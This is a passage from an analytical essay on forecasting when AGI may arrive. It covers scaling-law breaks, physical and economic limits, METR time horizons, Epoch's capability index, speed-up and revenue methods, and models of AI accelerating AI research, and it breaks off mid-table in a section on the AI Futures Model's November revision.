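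A rough calculation supports gw's account. At METR's rates, a loss of 0.91 for GPT-4 in early 2023 would have fallen to about 0.85 by February 2026 and 0.73 by November. If the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 applied to OpenAI's code, these drops would correspond to the following growth in effective compute for pretraining:

| Assumed lowest possible loss | Three years to February 2026 | Next nine months |
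|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.60 | 4-fold | 70-fold |

At 22-fold a year, effective compute would normally grow about tenfold in nine months, which is within the range in the last column. But over three years it would grow about 10,000-fold, and even at 3.6-fold a year it would grow 47-fold. So the slow years before 2026 look more unusual than the fast months that followed. The exponent for OpenAI's code could be quite different, but two- or fourfold growth over three years would look normal only if the difference were very large.

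Techkoll's comparison with Anthropic fits this too. METR says part of the difference between the companies may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. nostalgebraist makes a related argument about ability scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got large-scale reinforcement learning working later. In both cases, a company's late adoption of a known technique could be mistaken for an acceleration in research.

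The third possibility is measurement error. In Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. One possible cause is the change of tokenizer before GPT-4o. If it made all the later losses about 11% too high, as in the earlier example, the corrected loss would fall by 0.048 a year before the break and 0.140 a year after it. There would still be a break, but the loss would fall only about three times as fast after it. Ord also raised the worry about newer models' training on code, which Ivanov's results partly address.

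Delayed scaling looks like the best explanation for most of the break, though the evidence for it is public remarks rather than training records. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. If gw is right, neither of METR's lines is a good guide to the next few years, because one covers the delay and the other covers the period of catching up. Loss improved by an average of about 0.05 a year from GPT-4 to the internal model of November 2026. At that pace, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 in mid-2027, between the dates implied by the two lines.

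### Power, chips and text

Even if methods keep improving, physical limits will eventually constrain the growth of raw compute. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips each perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and need about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking. A one-gigawatt site could run about 500,000 of them, and at 40% of full speed they would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

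That is well above the compute used for most Claude models of 2026, so power doesn't rule out much larger runs. But the recent growth rate would soon become difficult to sustain. If compute for the largest run grows fourfold a year and chips do 40% more work per watt each year, the power needed grows 2.9-fold a year. A one-gigawatt run would grow to 23 gigawatts in three years, about the output of 23 large nuclear reactors. Spreading the work over several sites or training for longer would only postpone the problem.

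Memory chips are already scarce. IDC, a market research firm, estimated in December 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. AI companies could therefore at most roughly double their share by outbidding phone and computer makers. Further growth would require new factories, which take years to build, or getting more out of each chip.

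Money also limits how long compute can keep growing. If the cost of the largest training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, it would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in about eight years, close to 1% of the present world economy. AI companies could pay that only if their revenue also grew enormously.

Text may run short sooner. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a single run would use all of it at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Patel and Han note that developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much data per parameter, so that the models are cheaper to run. At that ratio, a run would use all the text at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Beyond that point, developers have to repeat text, generate it, buy private data or build larger models.

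None of these limits would stop progress. Suppose a power shortage held the growth of compute to 1.4-fold a year, the assumed annual gain in computation per watt. If algorithmic efficiency still grew sixfold a year, effective compute would grow 8.4-fold. But if a lack of compute for experiments also halved algorithmic progress, measured in orders of magnitude, efficiency would grow about 2.4-fold a year and effective compute only 3.4-fold.

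### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies and governments could also choose to slow down. Pachocki proposed common limits on loss for this purpose, and Kaplan writes that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, says that AI companies have agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards and best practices. Binding limits could slow development, but agreeing on standards won't necessarily do so.

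Ivanov estimates that capping pretraining loss could at most halve the pace of progress, assuming his results for open models also apply to the leading closed ones. Models would keep improving through reinforcement learning and other methods that don't change this loss. An ability that would have arrived in five years could then take up to ten.

A pause could also delay AGI by less time than the pause lasts. Lorica notes that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models. If training runs stopped growing for two years but research continued as before, efficiency would still rise 36-fold at the sixfold annual rate. Effective compute would then be 1.1 orders of magnitude below where it would have been without the freeze, a gap equal to about ten months of normal growth.

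Forecasters can't infer the chance of a slowdown from a compute trend, so they have to state what they assume about it. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 60% chance by 2032 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. Someone who published the 60% without mentioning that it assumes no slowdown would appear to disagree with someone who published the 48%, although both could hold the same views.

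### How the errors combine

As before, the wait is the number of orders of magnitude still needed, divided by the number gained each year. Suppose effective compute now stands at 10²⁶ FLOP and AGI requires between 10²⁹ and 10³², so that the requirement is uncertain by three orders of magnitude. Growth is uncertain by a factor of two, from 0.65 to 1.3 orders a year. Counting from December 2026, the extremes are:

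| Compute still needed | Growth of 1.3 orders a year | Growth of 0.65 orders a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 2.3 years (early 2029) | 4.6 years (mid-2031) |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 4.6 years (mid-2031) | 9.2 years (early 2036) |

The longest wait is four times the shortest, but either extreme would require both errors to be at their worst, so the likely range is narrower. Each input range extends a factor of 1.41 either side of its middle. If each is an 80% interval and the errors are independent, the combined factor is 1.63, because the logarithms of the two factors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The 80% interval for the wait is then about 2.8 to 7.5 years, or from late 2029 to mid-2034.

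In this example, the two uncertainties contribute equally. The growth rate matters more when the gap is larger. If AGI needed 10 to 13 more orders of magnitude, the same three orders of uncertainty would change the wait by only 30%, while uncertainty about the growth rate would still change it by a factor of two.

The parts of the growth rate (spending, hardware and algorithms) also tend to rise and fall together. If investors lose confidence in AI, they will pay for fewer chips and fewer researchers, and researchers with fewer chips will test fewer ideas. A forecaster who treats errors in the three parts as independent will therefore publish too narrow a range of dates.

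## Can measured abilities be extrapolated directly?

A forecaster can plot what AI systems can do against their release dates and extend the line, instead of forecasting compute, methods and loss separately. The forecaster doesn't need to know how much compute a model used, because a single growth rate covers everything that developers improved. The forecast is right only if those improvements together continue at their past pace. The method also requires a scale on which ability rises steadily, and a point on that scale that counts as AGI.

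### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known scale of this kind is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

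1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
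5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.
6. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve. In slightly different notation, it is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b·log₂(h/t)

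Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, b averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

Other curves are possible. Toby Ord suggests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would then halve with every h hours added to the task. The table compares the two curves for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

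| Length of task | Success, METR's curve (b = 0.6) | Success, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 74% | 81% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% | 1% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 2% | Almost 0% |

A customer who needs reliable work can delegate only much shorter tasks. On METR's curve, this model would succeed on 80% of 5.4-hour tasks and 99% of tasks that take about eight minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

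### From one hour to 27

| METR's estimate published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best model then available | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public model | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

The doubling time has shortened since METR's first paper, which estimated seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported 3.6 months. The first and last rows of the table imply about four months per doubling, but this estimate is cruder than a fit to many models because it uses only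 two points, from different sets of tasks.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon and publicly predicted a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. Her extrapolation held up better than her reaction to Opus 4.6, although the November figure comes from different tasks.

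### Extending the line

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for any target horizon is

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, this gives:

| Target | Doublings needed | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours), 50% success | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
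| A working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| A working year, 80% success | 8.5 | 31 months (mid-2029) | 60 months (late 2031) |

The last row assumes that b stays at 0.6. Requiring 80% success then adds 2.3 doublings to any target, which takes eight months at the fast pace and 16 at the slow one.

The doubling time could also keep shrinking. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working year in 17 months instead of 22. After 36 months the formula would give an infinite horizon, because the doubling times of 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 and so on add up to 36. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

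The pace could also fall. If recent progress was fast partly because developers expanded reinforcement learning from a small base, they will have less room to expand it once it takes up a large share of their compute. METR hasn't seen a slowdown, so it can't estimate where abilities would level off. Small changes in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, as they would for a bend in a scaling law.

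### How accurate are the horizons?

Long tasks are the hardest to measure, because few exist and METR often has to guess how long a person would take. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had, and in November it added longer ones. Revising the tasks doesn't necessarily change the estimates much. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models after an earlier revision in January, most of the new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals.

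The growth rate seems more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's speed and another's would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that shift would move the working-year date by only a little over four months, whereas using the seven-month doubling time would move it by almost two years.

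ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, it underestimated how long those tasks take, and recent models' horizons have grown even faster than the chart shows.

Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always raise its difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian re-analyzed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 software tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length. It hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that a steady doubling time can hide uneven progress. Nobody knows whether difficulty rises gently or steeply between tasks that take a working month and tasks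 that take a working year.

The 50% success rate also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the tasks where results were mixed.

### Checkable work and judgment

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that can score the answer. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or an outside contractor could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project might need much less time. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do any task that would take an experienced programmer 27 hours.

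Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. Their update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but forecasters can't infer how fast from a 3.6-month doubling time for software.

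Measured abilities may improve faster than others, partly because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the results. Epoch AI found that AI progress has recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have accelerated as much in work that is harder to check. METR also reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

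*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work followed the same trend after a fixed delay, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or 18 months at the fast pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026, so the gap was widening. The comparison is indirect because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from other test scores, but it suggests that a date read off METR's chart is too early for ordinary research work.

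### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies much the same curve to existing benchmarks in several fields, and uses a different method for data on self-driving cars. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to more than 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tests of operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

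A low starting point delays every target by the same amount, while a slower growth rate delays distant targets more. A horizon that is 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, which takes a little under two years to make up at four months per doubling. A hundredfold improvement takes about 2.2 years at four months per doubling, but 11 years at 20 months per doubling.

In some work, how long a task takes a person hardly predicts whether AI will succeed at it, so a time horizon has no clear meaning. METR found that models answered questions about long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, perhaps because a question about an hour of film doesn't take many more steps to answer than one about a minute. The time a person needs also hardly predicts whether AI will succeed on projects in the Remote Labor Index.

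METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it chose fields that already had benchmarks, and it suspects people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Its figures are from July 2025, so the levels are well out of date.

### One index for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) avoids the need for human times. Ho and colleagues built it with item-response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, which estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. In outline,

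score = σ(k·(C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from earlier, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the scores at once gives every model a C and every benchmark a D. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on both of their benchmarks.

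The next table uses made-up benchmarks with k = 0.1.

| Model's capability | Easy test (D = 120) | Hard test (D = 150) | Very hard test (D = 190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% | 2% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% | 12% |

At the leading models' pace of 16.6 points a year, each row is a little over a year after the one above it. Progress would seem to have nearly stopped to someone who watched only the easy test, and to have just begun to someone who watched only the very hard one. If the trend continued, models would reach 88% on the very hard test at a capability of 210, about 2.4 years after the last row. Graders could check this forecast. Forecasts of this kind are possible only once some models have scored above zero on a test, because a test that every model fails completely could have any difficulty above the present range.

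A linear trend in ECI doesn't necessarily mean that AI's abilities are improving at a constant rate. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. ECI can rank models, but a 20-point gain needn't be equally useful everywhere on the scale. For example, replacing each score with 2^(ECI/10) would turn scores of 130, 150 and 170 into 8,192, 32,768 and 131,072. The models' order and their performance on every test would be unchanged, but the linear trend would become exponential.

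The time horizon is a similar rescaling. In METR's curve, a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, so if ability rises linearly on that scale, the horizon grows exponentially. The same models can therefore be described as making linear or exponential progress.

A high ECI score also does not guarantee useful work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores, but Hong found that they and other models fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard.

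### Speed-up and revenue

The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to predict its Automated Coder milestone, when AI can do all the coding at a leading developer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for predicting the milestone. But the required horizon was a guess. Kokotajlo had put it at three years, with an 80% success rate, and cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

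By August the forecasters preferred another method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons should grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the predicted date a great deal.

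They now start from the speed-up that AI gives programmers at the leading companies. A speed-up of 1 means no benefit, so they assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially:

wait = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (present − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a target speed-up of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up minus one. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

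Estimates of the present speed-up vary widely. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave a typical figure of 4. The table shows the result for each value, keeping the five-month doubling time. It also includes a target of 32, the median from the forecasters' full model.

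| Present speed-up | Target of 20 | Target of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | August 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 | January 2028 |

Choosing between the study and the survey moves the date by about 20 months, compared with about four months for changing the target. Better measurements of the present could therefore improve this forecast considerably, which is an advantage over a forecast based on a horizon threshold that nobody can measure yet.

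METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of such a measurement. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't give the speed-up over working without AI. It also used a single task with an easily measured result. But it replaced employees' impressions with a randomized comparison, and repeating it with each new model would give a trend.

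Lifland and colleagues also use AI companies' revenue, which has the advantage that customers pay only for what they find useful. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion by early 2026. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt AI, so it can rise without any new ability. The trend also can't last long, because four more years of growth at that rate would turn $10 billion into $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy.

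The three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The methods' agreement isn't strong confirmation, since the same people chose the inputs for all three and put them into the same model of effective compute. The forecasters' overall medians in August still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, whose 90th-percentile date was 2070. In November, Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

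### Is there a threshold for AGI?

METR counts only coherent tasks that nobody could easily split up, so a working year is a less natural threshold than it sounds, even though people do jobs for years. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. A nurse's year consists largely of short tasks, so an AI system with a horizon of a few hours in nursing might manage much of the thinking involved. A system with a 2,000-hour horizon in software might still be unable to do any of it.

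If the right horizon could be anywhere from a working month to a working century, the range covers about ten doublings. That alone spreads the predicted date over three years at the fast pace and six at the slow one. If no finite horizon is enough, the chart can't be used to predict a date.

The threshold for speed-up has a clearer meaning. By the weak-link formula from earlier, a 20-fold speed-up requires AI to take over 95% of the time spent on coding, assuming that AI's own work takes no time. A 20-fold speed-up is therefore a reasonable sign that a company barely needs human programmers, but it doesn't show that AI can do other jobs. For ECI, a forecaster could note the score after AGI had arrived, but the way the index is constructed gives no basis for choosing a threshold in advance. A revenue threshold covers every kind of work that customers pay for, but it has the opposite problem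 to a horizon threshold, because AI could do most of the world's work and still bring in little money if competition made it very cheap.

A forecaster who defines AGI by a list of tasks could draw a separate trend for each kind of work, decide how long and how reliably a system must work in each, and predict the date when enough kinds of work meet those thresholds. METR expects the date of automation to depend on the last skills that AI acquires, so it matters that some kinds of work have no trend. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks in METR's comparison barely test the main skills of either.

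## What if AI speeds up AI research?

People did most of the research behind the trends that forecasters extrapolate. If AI takes over more of that research, each model helps developers build the next one sooner, and a line fitted to past data gives dates for AGI that are too late. The size of the error depends on whether each improvement adds enough research capacity to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

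### A minimal growth equation

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labor. The constant λ sets how much extra labor speeds up research, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, which gives

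dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

If ε is zero, A doubles at a steady pace, as in an ordinary trend line. Otherwise, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| ε | Second doubling | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
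| 0.39 | 3.4 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 22.5 months | 45 months |
| −0.20 | 5.2 months | 30 months | 91 months |

The value 0.39 comes from Chan and colleagues, whose central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With this value, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so A becomes infinite in a finite time. If A initially grows at a rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, this takes 16.65 months. The first doubling takes only 3.94 months because the growth rate rises during it. Chan and colleagues take the infinity as a sign that the equation has stopped applying. Physical limits must eventually push λ below β.

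Equations of this type have a poor record as literal forecasts. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues fitted such an equation to two millennia of world population data and found that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026.

### Why experiments could hold progress back

Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and AI can't overcome a shortage of chips by thinking alone. Suppose research depends equally on labor and on experiment compute K, so that E is proportional to (A·K)^(1/2). If K stays fixed, ε becomes λ/2 − β = 0.70 − 1.01 = −0.31, and progress slows down even though AI does all the labor. With these values, labor would have to count for more than 72% of research input (1.01/1.40) for progress to speed up without more chips. If K keeps growing exponentially, progress settles at a steady rate that depends on how fast K grows.

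This calculation treats λ as the return to labor and compute together. If the published estimate describes labor alone, it may already include some of the compute bottleneck. AI might also choose better experiments and so need fewer of them.

Training time also slows progress, because an idea can't help with research until a developer has trained a model that uses it. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay prevents A from becoming infinite, but growth can still be very fast. With Chan and colleagues' values and a four-month delay, the total number of doublings would eventually grow by about 39% every four months.

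### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether this feedback has begun comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, dated November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

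METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measurement is the rise in scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
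| Other reasonable ways to analyze those scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the last figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

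Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

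### Late reinforcement learning?

nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) caused the break in Anthropic's scores, and that Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI did. If RL had doubled the pace in 2024 and coding agents had then doubled it again, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's pace has doubled only once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to cause it.

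Two other facts fit this explanation. METR's figure for all developers is only 1.4, as we would expect if OpenAI's earlier speed-up is already part of the baseline. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, which ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by mid-August, but the company's ability scores have risen at a roughly constant rate since the 2024 break.

Some replies address the simpler theory that the release of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, caused a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could support this theory, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, replots METR's data and shows a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before. This rules out a jump with no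 change in slope, but not nostalgebraist's account, in which RL also makes the line permanently steeper.

METR's stronger reply is that other factors may have started the acceleration but AI is now sustaining it. The public can't evaluate this because METR's reasons are redacted. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but a company can move compute from pretraining to RL without increasing the total.

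If late RL explains the break, Anthropic's line should stay straight and then flatten. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, expected the fast pace to fade in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable fraction of compute. dprkay thinks RL's share may already be too high to double again. If AI is speeding up AI research, the line should get steeper, and other companies with equally good agents should show a second break. Late RL seems a good explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, but the public data don't yet show what is driving it now.

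### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, because better methods account for only part of the growth in effective compute. At the earlier growth rates of 3.6-fold a year for compute and sixfold for methods, methods would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace without faster growth in compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

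Researchers need both labor and experiments to improve methods. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays on trend, labor has to speed up by the square of the speedup in progress, so making progress two to three times faster requires labor to speed up four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that the required speedup in labor today may be about tenfold.

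That is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, they said the latest internal model made their work 12 times as fast. But people find it hard to estimate such speedups. In a survey by METR (2026), the median reported speedup from AI was threefold, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4- to twofold. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

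Kwa (2026) relies on output instead of impressions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and AI-written code may well be less concise.

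Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if AI sped up Anthropic's staff fourfold, the company would be just as happy with no AI and staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, considered that very unlikely. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a similar test to a sevenfold speed-up. A company with that speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best models.

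OpenAI asked its own researchers about this kind of trade. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That is far below 12, although it comes from a different company and measures the gain over an older model rather than over no AI.

Tadepalli suspects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from running more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, and a company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend multiplies the pace of progress by 1.24. The speed-up implied by OpenAI's survey multiplies it by another 1.10 to 1.12. Together, the two effects multiply the pace by about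 1.4, which happens to match METR's figure for all developers but is well short of the 1.9 for Anthropic. Tadepalli thinks the true effect of AI is somewhat larger than the survey implies.

This matters for predicting when AGI will arrive because the two causes have different limits. AI can keep making researchers faster as it improves, but a company can double the share of its chips used for experiments only a few times before it has none left for training or customers.

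### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project uses a much fuller version of the growth equation. Its inputs include forecasts of training compute, experiment compute and the number of human researchers. The model then works in four steps:

1. It sets the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. For this, each forecaster weights the three methods described earlier, which use time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue.
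2. As effective compute approaches that amount, AI does more of the coding. This allows more experiments, within the limits of experiment compute.
3. AI also improves at "research taste", which is the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) needs better taste than the best people.
4. More and better experiments improve the software, which raises effective compute and returns the model to step 2.

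For example, Kokotajlo's speed-up trend put the Automated Coder 21 months away. If effective compute grows by 1.33 orders of magnitude a year, it will be about 2.3 orders of magnitude higher by then than it is today. If AI speeds up AI research, effective compute can reach that level sooner, which brings the date forward. In August, Lifland and colleagues added the requirement that developers train a new model before they benefit from better software, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

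### The November revision

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, put the probability of an acceleration that large by November 2026 below 4%.

They responded by keeping the model and discarding every simulated history that didn't match the new estimate. They also tried several simpler methods.

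| Method | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
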